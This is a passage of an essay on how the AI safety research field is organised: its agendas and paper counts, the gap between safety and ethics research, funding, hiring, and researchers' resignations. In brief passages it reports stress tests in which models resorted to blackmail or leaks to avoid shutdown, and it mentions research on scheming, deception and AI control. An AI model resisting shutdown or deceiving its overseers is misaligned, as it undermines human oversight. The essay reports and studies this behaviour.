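Respondents accurately predicted how their colleagues ranked research agendas, so the preference for evaluations and interpretability is unlikely to rest on a misunderstanding of each other's views. Agendas are easier to observe than private forecasts because they appear in papers and job advertisements.

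AE Studio suspects that researchers favour evaluations and interpretability because these offer quick, measurable and prestigious progress. It calls them a "local optimum", meaning better than nearby options but perhaps not the best overall. The company has an interest in this conclusion, because it pursues what it calls neglected approaches and says that most of them would count as theory, which is unpopular. The ranking of agendas does not depend on that interest, but the survey did not test AE Studio's explanation for it.

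### What people work on

The agendas that were popular in the survey are also popular in later counts. *Whose Safety?* used a language model to sort papers accepted by ten leading conferences from 2020 to 2025, and identified 2,182 about AI safety. Of these, 761 were about interpretability, 422 about red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), and 398 about alignment training, which together make up 72%. Two safety papers picked at random would have about a 20% chance of sharing one of the study's 19 subjects, compared with 5% if every subject had the same number of papers.

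*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted by topic 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about making better use of human feedback in training and 24% were about interpretability. None was mainly about the risks of AI systems interacting with one another.

The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* covers blog posts as well as papers. It includes 772 pieces of work, not counting its separate lists for individual companies. The table compares these sources with a 2025 estimate of the staff of 68 organizations doing technical safety research.

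| What is counted | Interpretability | Evaluations and red-teaming | Theory and provable safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,182 conference papers, 2020–2025 (*Whose Safety?*) | 35% | 25% | 2% |
| 80 company papers, 2022–2024 (Delaney and colleagues) | 24% | 11%, evaluations only | 3% |
| 772 papers and posts, 2025 (*Shallow review*) | 26% | 24% | 8% |
| About 620 full-time staff, 2025 | 20% | 16% | 2% |

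These figures are rough. The staff estimate puts each organization in a single category, so it counts all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers under interpretability, and it misses many academics. The *Shallow review* lists only "some outputs" for each agenda, and its compilers admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems". AE Studio also complained that the three works listed under its neglected approaches had the right links but invented titles.

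The results also depend on what counts as safety. *Whose Safety?* used a narrow definition centred on highly capable systems and found 1,282 safety papers in 2025. *Brainrot* (2026) used a broader definition and found more than 2,000 at a similar set of conferences in the same year. Its leading subjects were information hazards, such as leaks of private data, and discrimination and hate speech. Broad categories can also exaggerate concentration. The *Shallow review* divides interpretability into 14 kinds of work, some with little in common.

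Still, interpretability accounts for at least a fifth of the total in every row of the table, and theory for less than a tenth. The field is moderately concentrated on the subjects that AE Studio's respondents preferred. These counts can't show whether those are the wrong subjects, which is what AE Studio implies with the phrase "local optimum".

According to *Whose Safety?*, the share of safety papers about *agent foundations*, the mathematical study of idealized agents, fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. But conferences published about as many of these papers in both years, six out of 34 and about eight out of 1,282. The share fell because other subjects grew enormously. Theory did lose institutions in 2024, when MIRI turned from research to policy and communications, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, an early home of research on existential risk, closed.

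New subjects have also appeared. The *Shallow review* describes emergent misalignment as a new agenda and lists 17 works on it. In emergent misalignment, training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in many others. At least 24 safety organizations started in 2024, many of them small and specialized. So many new organizations would be unlikely if the field had settled on a fixed list of problems, though some of them chose popular subjects such as interpretability.

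### Who works with whom

AI safety researchers seldom write papers with AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as discrimination by systems already in use. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analyzes 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. The study uses keywords to label papers and authors as safety, ethics or mixed, then measures *homophily*, the share of collaborations that join two people with the same label.

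Homophily, the share of co-authorships within the same group, was 83.1%. It would have been about 51% if authors who worked only on safety and those who worked only on ethics had paired at random. The groups are also far apart in the wider network, where chains of up to five co-authorships connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels.

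Roytburg and Miller stress how few people connect the two groups. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. But the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of this dependence comes from the shape of the network rather than a divide between safety and ethics. The divide is real, but 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network had a mixed record, with work on both sides.

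Ethics and safety researchers also share some concerns. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. Both sets dealt with transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance, although ethics papers focused more on existing harms and safety papers on anticipated ones.

The 83.1% homophily figure measures how separate safety research is from ethics research. It doesn't measure how varied safety research is, and it would be the same whether safety authors all studied interpretability or each studied something different.

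### The charge of insularity

Transformer's essay on insularity links the two kinds of narrowness. It argues that safety researchers built their own system for training people, paying them and publishing their work because universities were too slow and too poor. It says that research "coalesces around a few small clusters, rather than spreading bets widely" because few outsiders examine it. Some language researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and rediscover existing methods. The essay also cites critics of research on *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. They fear that a close-knit group already worried about rogue AI will read too much into ambiguous behaviour, as some scientists did when they tried to teach apes language.

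Safety researchers defend their publishing habits mainly by citing speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. Academics were partly responsible for safety researchers' separation from academia. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe".

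Speed is a good reason to publish online first, but it does not address whether publishing outside academia causes research to cluster. The *Shallow review*, which includes the field's own forums, has a smaller share of interpretability and a larger share of theory than the conferences do, which is the opposite of what one would expect if publishing outside academia caused the clustering. The comparison is imperfect because the review was meant to cover every agenda, including obscure ones.

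### Money and mentors

If donors decide what researchers study, work on a subject should increase after grants for it arrive. A 2026 tally of 79 grants to the field, worth $764 million, fits this pattern for *AI control*, which aims to get useful work safely from models that may be trying to subvert their overseers. Redwood Research, the nonprofit that developed the idea, received about $32 million between 2021 and 2023, before the subject became popular.

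Earmarked grants don't explain the rise of evaluations well. Specialist groups such as ARC Evals and Apollo started in 2022 and 2023, but nearly all of the $97 million in grants earmarked for evaluations came in 2024 and 2025, much of it from governments. Grants explain interpretability even less well. It received only about $1 million in earmarked grants, yet the number of interpretability papers posted online each year rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. The number of safety papers as a whole grew slightly faster, from 351 to 3,813. Hendrycks blamed Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers for the surge of interest in interpretability, but these figures suggest that much of it came from the field's general growth.

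However, the tally understates the influence of donors. It leaves out what companies spend on their own researchers, which matters a lot for interpretability. Its largest category, at $326 million, is *field-building*, which includes fellowships and other support for people entering the field. A donor who funds a fellowship can affect what people study through the choice of mentors, but this would not appear in the tally as a grant to any agenda.

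If mentors pass on their interests, fellows should end up working on the subjects their mentors study. MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, is prominent enough to have an effect. Transformer reports that its applications rose about twentyfold in three years and that its admission rate is nearly as low as Harvard's. But applicants already have preferences. Among 719 people who applied to two MATS programmes in 2024 and gave their sex, mechanistic interpretability skewed most towards men and governance most towards women. Students can also influence their teachers, as Saphra and Wiegreffe suggested. To measure the effect of mentors, a programme would have to record what fellows wanted to study before they arrived and what they worked on afterwards.

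### Models, profits and measurable progress

If access to models shapes research agendas, companies should do the research that needs the largest models, and academics should choose subjects they can study on smaller ones. The counts roughly match this. Human feedback was the largest subject at companies, and interpretability was the largest at conferences. Delaney and colleagues point out that interpretability suits universities because it does not require the largest models and lends itself to publication. Still, researchers' beliefs about access may matter as much as their actual access. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers think they must join a company to work on the best models, although some company employees report having little more access than academics.

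Companies also have their own reasons to prefer some subjects. Delaney and colleagues considered whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful. The number of papers posted online about it and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as it became a standard part of building commercial models. Commercial usefulness can therefore explain the popularity of alignment training without any appeal to beliefs about extinction.

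If researchers prefer work whose progress they can measure, subjects with quick experiments and numerical scores should dominate, and slow conceptual work should be rare. This explanation fits the counts best. *Whose Safety?* found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, compared with 69% of ethics papers, and that only about 1% included studies of people. A researcher who expects AGI within two years also has little reason to begin a five-year project.

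Counting papers exaggerates this pattern, since a subject that produces results every few months yields more papers than one that needs years of thought. Reviewers at machine-learning conferences also favor quantitative results, whatever the topic. The staff estimate avoids both problems, and it still finds that only about 2% of researchers work on theory. Funding may explain some of that shortage, because donors and employers also want to see progress.

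### What is left for mission hiring

If tests of commitment caused the concentration, it should be weaker among researchers who never took one. Most people who publish on safety probably never did. Using a broad definition of safety, Roytburg and Miller identified 9,634 people who had published only on safety, about fifteen times the estimated staff of the 68 safety organizations. Most of these people cannot have passed a safety organization's interview, yet they still concentrate on interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training.

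Few conference papers study the dangers that most worry alignment researchers. AI control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk together account for 28 of the 2,182 papers in *Whose Safety?*, or 1.3%. Similar subjects make up about 8% of the works in the *Shallow review*, which draws more on safety organizations and their forums. People who care strongly about the mission may therefore add variety to the field by studying problems that other AI researchers neglect.

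Anthropic offers some support for this. In 2024 Delaney and colleagues found only one company paper that deliberately created examples of deception or other worrying behaviour in models, and they did not expect companies to gain much more incentive to do such work. Their analysis left out employees' values. In June 2025 Anthropic published stress tests in which 16 models, including its own, resorted to blackmail or leaks to avoid being shut down. The company had no obvious commercial incentive to publish this, but a staff chosen for its commitment might have led it to do so. A few leaders may equally have made the decision, or the company may have wanted to build a reputation for candour.

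None of these counts separates employers that test for commitment from those that do not, so they cannot rule out an effect within particular organizations.

Even without testing applicants' commitment, employers shape research agendas by recruiting for them, and managers can change direction without replacing anyone. Google DeepMind announced in late 2025 that it was pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work, according to Transformer.

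## Whether researchers arrive with shared views or acquire them

People who work together may agree because they already agreed when they applied, because the work or their colleagues changed their minds, or because those who disagreed have left. A values interview mainly affects whether new recruits agree. To judge how much the interview matters, we need to know what people believed on their first day.

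### Attraction, selection and attrition

*The People Make the Place* (1987), by the psychologist Benjamin Schneider, is the best-known account of how organizations fill up with similar people. In his account, founders hire people who suit their goals. Others apply because they are attracted to the people already there, the organization picks those who seem to fit, and recruits who turn out not to fit leave. Over the years the members become more alike in personality, even if no individual changes. Schneider thought this helped a young organization but could leave an older one unable to adapt. Cremer raised a similar worry about effective altruism three decades later.

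Schneider and three colleagues tested the prediction in 1998 using Myers–Briggs Type Indicator personality results from about 13,000 managers at 142 American organizations. Managers in the same organization tended to have similar personalities. But all of them already held their jobs, so the data could not show whether personality had affected who applied, who was hired or who stayed. Satterwhite and colleagues (2009) found that people in the same occupation were more alike than people in the same organization. Two machine-learning engineers at rival AI companies may therefore have more in common than an engineer and a lawyer at the same company.

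Personality also differs from opinion, which can change much faster. With opinions, the explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | New recruits, compared with similar people who did not join | The same employees some years later | People who leave, compared with those who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection by employer or applicant | Already hold different views | No change | Similar views |
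| Influence after joining | Similar views | Closer to their colleagues' views | Similar views |
| Attrition | Similar views | No change | Different views |

A survey that compares newcomers with veterans cannot show whether a company changed its researchers' views or the researchers who disagreed left. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 researchers think its strategy is mistaken. Interviewers ignore candidates' views on the strategy, so one in five recruits is also a sceptic, and nobody ever changes their mind. Each year, 40% of sceptics leave, compared with 10% of everyone else. After five years, only about 3% of those remaining from any year's intake are sceptics. A visitor who found that 20% of newcomers and 3% of veterans were sceptics would probably conclude that the company had changed the sceptics' minds.

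Researchers can avoid this mistake by following the same people over time. Jennifer Chatman (1991) tracked 171 new auditors at eight large American accounting firms and compared their values with those of their firms. Auditors whose values matched their firm's at the start settled in faster and stayed longer. Those who spent more time with mentors and at the firm's social events came to share more of its values. Selection, influence and attrition therefore all affected how closely auditors' values matched their firm's.

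Bardi and colleagues (2014) found that selection had a stronger effect than later changes in values. They followed police recruits, psychology and business students, and Polish migrants to Britain. All the groups had values that suited their new situation almost from the start. Afterwards, values changed noticeably only among the migrants, whose whole lives had changed.

Political opinions can change much more. In the 1930s Theodore Newcomb studied Bennington, a small, isolated women's college in Vermont where most students came from well-off conservative families and most teachers were liberal. In the 1936 presidential election, 62% of first-year students favoured the Republican candidate, compared with 43% of second-years and 15% of older students. Newcomb also followed individual students and found that many changed their minds.

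An alignment researcher's desire to prevent a catastrophe is more like the values that Bardi and colleagues measured, and she may well have it before she is hired. Her risk estimate or opinion of interpretability may well form at work, since it is more like a Bennington student's choice of candidate. The 2020 survey in which 69% of researchers had become more doubtful of the *Superintelligence* scenario since their first year fits this pattern. But it reached only people who were still in the field, so it missed anyone who had changed their mind and left.

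Some researchers clearly held their views before their employer existed. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that his former manager, Evan Hubinger, has worked on AI safety problems for almost a decade. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so its interview and culture can't have caused Hubinger's interest in the danger, though either could have affected how great he thinks it is.

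### The weapons scientists at Livermore

Influence seems to have mattered more at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who had previously campaigned against such weapons, spent time among its scientists in the late 1980s. His book *Nuclear Rites* (1996) describes a politically varied staff that included liberals and conservatives, regular churchgoers, and people who had opposed the Vietnam War.

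Few of them had joined out of enthusiasm for the bomb. They mentioned interesting physics, superb equipment, good pay, and freedom from teaching and chasing grants. Some thought it was more ethical to work on nuclear weapons than on conventional ones, because armies actually use conventional weapons.

Yet they came to share what Gusterson calls the laboratory's central axiom, that they built nuclear weapons so that nobody would use them. He traces this to their experience at work. Newcomers waited months for a security clearance while investigators looked into their private lives. Once cleared, they could not discuss their work with their families, so only their colleagues fully understood it.

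Nuclear tests mattered most. A designer had to get a proposal past critical colleagues, spend a long time preparing the device, and then wait anxiously to see whether it worked. Gusterson compares this to an initiation ritual. A successful test raised the designer's standing and gave them the experience of controlling an immensely destructive device. After several tests, the scientists came to feel they knew from experience that people could manage such weapons safely, though they still argued about arms control and missile defence.

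Livermore's staff disagreed about much but shared the assumption on which their work depended, as Cremer feared would happen in effective altruism. They came to share it without their employer testing their commitment. But Gusterson relied largely on what scientists remembered about joining, and people who have made a career of something may misremember why they started. Physicists who found the work abhorrent presumably never applied or had already left. His study shows that politically varied recruits can come to defend the same central belief, but it can't show how many of them would have rejected it when they joined.

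AI companies have no obvious equivalent of the nuclear test, though safely releasing one powerful model after another might give their staff similar confidence. David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports at OpenAI, drew the opposite lesson from a series of releases.

### Whether hardship changes minds

A demanding entry process could also change what recruits believe. Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills tested this in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959). They recruited 63 college women to join a discussion group on the psychology of sex. Some first had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter, supposedly to prove they could discuss the subject. Others read milder words, and the rest read nothing.

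All the women then listened to a deliberately dull recording about the mating behaviour of animals, which they thought was a live discussion by the group. Those who had gone through the embarrassing test gave it an average total rating of 97.6, compared with 81.8 after the mild test and 80.2 after no test. Aronson and Mills explained this by *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. A woman who had suffered to join a boring group could ease that discomfort by deciding that the group wasn't boring.

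The experimenters assigned the tests at random, so the women who took the harsh test were not keener to begin with. If the same thing happens in AI safety, a researcher who takes a large pay cut may come to think more highly of her employer's agenda, and a survey of recruits will overstate how well the pay cut selected people who already favoured it.

Critics suggested other explanations, such as the women's excitement at the explicit passages or their relief when the test was over. Gerard and Mathewson (1966) answered some of these objections by using electric shocks instead. Stronger shocks made people like a dull group more, but only if they thought the shocks were a condition of joining it.

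The effect has been harder to find outside the laboratory. Lodewijkx and Syroit (1997) studied real student initiations and found no sign that harsher treatment made newcomers like the group more. Cimino and Thomas (2022) followed six sets of recruits through months of hazing at an American fraternity and found little evidence that the hazing increased solidarity.

A 2024 study by 39 laboratories, with nearly 4,900 participants, also cast doubt on the theory behind the experiment. The theory predicts that people who freely choose to write an essay against their own opinion will shift towards the essay's position more than people who are told to write one, but the study found no such difference. Both groups did shift more than people who wrote about something neutral, so arguing for a view in writing may change people's minds more than suffering to join a group does.

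Well-paid researchers may feel dissonance less from hardship than from helping to build something they consider dangerous. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, describes this conflict in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). For years he played down his colleagues' warnings, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could continue work he loved. After ChatGPT appeared, he could no longer do so. Bengio was a university professor, so his experience suggests that attachment to the work can affect a researcher's beliefs without any pressure from a company, though this is only one man's account of his own motives.

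### The departures of 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after four months there and a longer period at OpenAI. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, so he was not an alignment researcher. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his statement, in which he accuses both companies of "gambling with our lives".

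Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed that no one else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. Bensinger's 2021 survey also found a difference in belief between employers. Coxon's impression is useful because few people have worked at both companies, but he could not know whether Anthropic hired people who already thought this way or taught them to.

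He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He would have passed a test of willingness to lose money, such as Anthropic's reported question about worthless stock, so the test would have let in someone ready to quit over a disagreement. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he expected that pressure to race would eventually force it to, so he disagreed with its strategy more than its aims.

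Some people give up more than others by resigning. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, cites internet users who thought anyone resigning for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. Spence's reasoning supports this view, since someone who has already made a fortune gives up less by leaving. Coxon gave up more than most, though he kept his shares in OpenAI.

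Neither company immediately answered the Associated Press's request for comment, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

Robinson had helped draft OpenAI's preparedness framework (its policy on dangerous capabilities) and had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay published in The Atlantic on 3 October, summarized in Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he objected to the company's method of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. He wanted precautions more like those in aviation and nuclear power. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".

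Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson as saying that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees". Rapid turnover could explain this, but so could growth alone. If a company doubled in size every year and nobody left, only about 9% of its staff would have been there that long.

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers in technology, has better figures on retention. In 2025 it reported that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. There was therefore less opportunity for departures to change the mix of views at Anthropic than at OpenAI. But the figures cover all kinds of staff, and they don't show whether the people who left held different views from those who stayed.

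爱范儿 also reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the same time and said they had mishandled sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, said the company had disclosed too little for outsiders to judge whether the dismissals were justified. There is no public evidence that the three were dismissed for their opinions, but other staff may still have become more cautious about voicing theirs.

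### Where the leavers go

On 8 October, Bengio appealed to safety-minded employees of frontier companies to leave. He grants that they have real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks the companies' safety work is not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also has jobs to fill at LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, and writes that it and similar groups lack time "and people like you".

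If the employees most worried about the race took his advice, the companies would lose the people most likely to object to the race. The economist Albert Hirschman described this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The members who care most about an organization's quality are often the first to leave when it declines, but they would also have complained most effectively had they stayed. Their departure reduces conflict within the organization without fixing its problems.

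Departures do not necessarily make the field more uniform. As with rejected applicants, the effect depends on whether the people who leave find other work in the field.

Many of the people known to have left AI companies stayed in the field. Benton was about to join METR because he thinks the public needs independent checks on what happens inside the companies. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, said he wanted to work on policy in the nonprofit sector, where he could publish more freely.

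The largest such movement also took place at OpenAI in 2024. Fortune (2024) lists eight departures that followed those of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the team working on the control of superhuman AI. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left in April, estimated that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Leike and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman went to Anthropic, a rival with a stronger reputation for safety, and Sutskever founded his own company.

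Others leave the field. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in early 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* reports that he cited conflicts over values, and he wrote in his letter that he wanted to study poetry. Nobody has published a count of how many departing researchers follow Benton's route and how many follow Sharma's. Counting public resignations would give a poor estimate, because people with a warning are more likely to announce that they are leaving.

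### Warnings from outside

Critics of AI companies also influence who applies to them. In 2025 Joe Rogero wrote that he always said no when promising software engineers asked him whether to work at a frontier AI company. He believes the companies mainly produce research that brings dangerous AI closer, and that most of their safety work makes this easier or helps excuse it.

Rogero considers several reasons safety-minded people give for joining anyway. Some hope to warn outsiders if they see something dangerous. He replies that companies keep their most important secrets for senior staff, that a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and that the evidence may not look alarming to outsiders. Others hope to influence the company's direction. He thinks they would first have to gain influence in an organization under heavy commercial pressure, without adopting its outlook as they rose. He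 credits the companies with some landmark alignment research, but doubts that one more researcher would make much difference.

Rogero's warning deters people as a low salary might, but it sorts them by belief much more directly. Readers who accept his argument conclude that the job would do harm, while those who reject it have no new reason not to apply. Suppose 100 safety-minded engineers are considering an AI company, and half of them already doubt its strategy. If the warning deters 40 of the doubters and five of the others, only ten of the 55 applicants (18%) are doubters, so the applicant pool is more favourable to the company's strategy than the original group was, even before interviews begin.

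The other 45 may go to employers Rogero recommends, including METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and policy groups. Since 40 of them are doubters, those employers also get a lopsided set of applicants. The warning separates people by opinion, much as exits do. It could also undermine the protective view of hiring, because the people who care most about safety may be the most likely to follow it, leaving the company to choose from applicants who care less.

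Career advisers have some of the same power. In 2024 an effective altruist urged 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board, arguing that the company had broken promises to its safety researchers. The person who ran the board replied that a listing was not an endorsement, and that the only OpenAI jobs still listed were in information security and direct safety work. One commenter doubted that anyone capable of useful safety research would need the board to learn that OpenAI was hiring. She thought a listing mainly made the job seem compatible with the values of people who were unsure whether to apply. If she was right, removing the listings would keep away hesitant applicants who cared about safety and make little difference to people who had never shared that concern.

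### Staff who disagree and stay

Some researchers who doubt their company's course stay and criticize it in public. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that two of Anthropic's senior researchers supported parts of Coxon's warning after he resigned. Hubinger wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that could "nudge" them towards better behaviour.

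These statements are good evidence that Anthropic's staff do not all think alike, but the disagreement they show is fairly narrow. Hubinger and Coxon seem to agree about the danger of AI and about how unprepared the company is, but differ over whether a person who believes these things should keep working there. Hubinger wrote that "we" believe AI could kill everyone, presenting the fear as common among his colleagues.

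There may be more disagreement than the public statements suggest. Benton writes that many safety researchers he knows at AI companies feel trapped, because stopping would leave the work to less conscientious people and continuing might make them part of an enormous harm. Coxon similarly told Time magazine, in a passage that Bengio quotes, that many colleagues had accepted that the race would happen and thought the best they could do was "put their head down" and make their own work as safe as possible. A manager could easily mistake such people for supporters of the company's strategy.

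Marks's impression that more senior staff are more concerned counts against the idea that the most frightened employees always leave soonest. If they did, the people who had been there longest should be the calmest. Either such departures are too few to matter, or something else outweighs their effect.

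## What shared beliefs do to research

Alignment researchers who share beliefs may be more likely to get results that confirm them. They may also work harder because they share a cause. Researchers have measured both effects among economists, officials and students, and theorists have modelled how much variety a group needs in order to learn.

### Finding what one already believes

In the most direct test, the sociologist Nate Breznau and two colleagues gave the same data to 158 researchers in 71 teams and asked them to estimate whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, the researchers said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Their 1,253 estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

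Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed these estimates and found that they tended to match the teams' views on immigration. Of the estimates from teams that opposed immigration, 11.9% showed a statistically significant fall in support for social programmes, compared with 2.8% from teams that favoured immigration. About two-thirds of the average gap came from combinations of five decisions, such as which countries to include and whether to count all immigrants or only recent arrivals. Each decision was defensible, so a team could reach an answer it liked without being dishonest.

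Other researchers dispute the result. The teams' average estimates differed little until Borjas and Breznau controlled for the researchers' academic disciplines, and only nine teams opposed immigration. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) argue that the way the study coded disciplines effectively removed four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. When they put those teams back, the effect was no longer statistically significant. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post about their comment, reports that they tried 84 versions of the analysis and found no significant effect in 81. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply that there was no coding error and stand by their conclusions.

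A reader of the blog post pointed out that some libertarians favour immigration because they hope it will weaken support for the welfare state, so it isn't obvious which answer a supporter of immigration would want. The experiment clearly shows that competent researchers can get very different answers from the same data, but the evidence that their politics influence which answer they get is much weaker.

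In *Political Language in Economics*, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024) studied a larger sample. They inferred the politics of 2,471 economists from their campaign donations and the petitions they had signed, then trained an algorithm to predict an economist's politics from the phrases in their papers. "Child care" and "minimum wage" suggested an author on the left, and "public choice" and "stock return" one on the right. Given one economist from each side, the best version of the algorithm told them apart about 72% of the time.

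Jelveh and colleagues compared these predictions with 237 published estimates of quantities that matter for policy, such as how a minimum wage affects employment. Authors whom the algorithm placed further right tended to report numbers that favour less government intervention. For example, one standard formula for the best tax rate on top earners is

rate = 1 / (1 + 1.5ε)

where ε measures how much their taxable income falls when taxes rise. Moving from the most left-wing to the most right-wing author in this part of the sample raised the expected estimate of ε by 0.24. An increase from 0.20 to 0.44 lowers the recommended tax rate from 77% to 60%.

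This is a correlation, and some economists may have changed their politics because of what they found. But the pattern also appeared when the algorithm used only the first half of each economist's papers, which makes that explanation less likely. The pattern was absent from 262 estimates with no clear political meaning, as expected if politics were the cause. The main weakness is that the authors' politics were known directly for only 46 of the estimates, and the correlation among those was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

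Jelveh and colleagues chose economics partly because the other social sciences have too few Republicans to compare with Democrats. In one count of Californian academics, economics had 2.8 registered Democrats for every Republican and sociology had 44. Alignment research could have the same problem. If everyone studying a question expects the same answer, nobody can check for bias by comparing their results with those of researchers who expect a different one.

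### Working harder for a shared mission

Agreement with an organization's leaders seems to improve some kinds of work. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) studied more than 15,000 procurement officers, who oversee the US government's contracts with private firms. These officers usually keep their jobs when the presidency changes hands, so Spenkuch and colleagues could compare each officer's work under a president of their own party with the same officer's work under a president of the other party.

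Contracts ran further over budget when the president was not from the contracting officer's party, by about 1% of their original value. On a $1 million contract, that is about $10,000 on top of a typical overrun of nearly $190,000. The effect was mostly in contracts above $25,000, where an officer's effort probably matters more, and it appeared among both Democratic and Republican officers. Officers who disagreed with the president did not receive harder contracts or heavier workloads. Low morale is a plausible cause, because federal employees reported in surveys that they worked harder and identified more with their organization's mission when their own party held the White House.

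Carpenter and Gong (2013), in *Motivating Agents*, found a much larger effect in an experiment during the 2012 presidential election. They asked students about their politics, and some weeks later randomly assigned them to prepare letters for Barack Obama's or Mitt Romney's campaign. Students assigned to the candidate they preferred completed 72% more letters than those assigned to the other candidate.

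Most of the difference came from students working for a candidate they opposed. Compared with students who had no strong preference, those who supported the campaign completed about a quarter more letters, while those who opposed it completed 43% fewer. An employer might therefore gain more by turning away opponents of its mission than by looking for enthusiasts. Paying 50 cents or a dollar per letter raised output by 86% among students assigned to a candidate they opposed, but by only 13% among the others. AI companies pay well, but they can't pay researchers this way, because no one can count insights as they are produced.

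Both studies support the protective view of hiring, but they concern disagreement about aims. A student who wants Romney to lose has a reason to do a bad job for his campaign, but a researcher who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe and doubts her laboratory's method has a reason to work hard to show that the method fails. Both studies also measured tasks in which more effort plainly produces better results, whereas a committed researcher can put a great deal of effort into defending a mistake.

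### Organizations that learn too fast

Cremer's argument that a group needs people who will notice its mistakes has an older counterpart in organizational theory, James March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). March simulated an organization whose 50 members have opinions on 30 yes-or-no questions about the world. The organization has an official view on each question, and each round every member who disagrees with it may adopt it. The official views also change, as the organization learns from members who are right about more questions than the official views are.

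Suppose that among these better-informed members, k more people reject the official view on a question than accept it. The official view then survives the round with probability

(1 − p)^k

where p measures how readily the organization learns. If p is 0.5 and k is 2, the official view survives a quarter of the time.

A smaller example shows what can go wrong. Ana is right about three questions, Boris about the first two, and Chen about only the first. The official view matches Chen's. For simplicity, suppose that p is 1, so the organization always accepts the better-informed majority's view, and that the members update their opinions before the organization does.

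If everyone adopts the official view at once, Ana and Boris abandon what they knew. Nobody's beliefs are then more accurate than the official view, so the organization has no one to learn from and stays wrong about two questions forever. If they instead keep their own opinions for a round, Ana and Boris both disagree with the official view on the second question, and the organization corrects it. They disagree with each other about the third, so the official answer stays wrong for now. In the next round, only Ana's beliefs are more accurate than the official view, and the organization learns the third answer from her.

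March found the same pattern in his simulations. Organizations whose members conformed slowly ended up knowing more, and a mix of fast and slow learners did better than a group whose members all learned at the mix's average speed. When members conformed quickly, moderate turnover helped because newcomers knew different things from the people they replaced, even though they knew less on average.

Hiring for agreement works like very fast learning by recruits, because they already hold the official view when they start. This applies only to the beliefs the employer screens for and any that correlate with them, so an organization that hires people who share its aim can still learn from them about its methods.

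### Colleagues who share results too quickly

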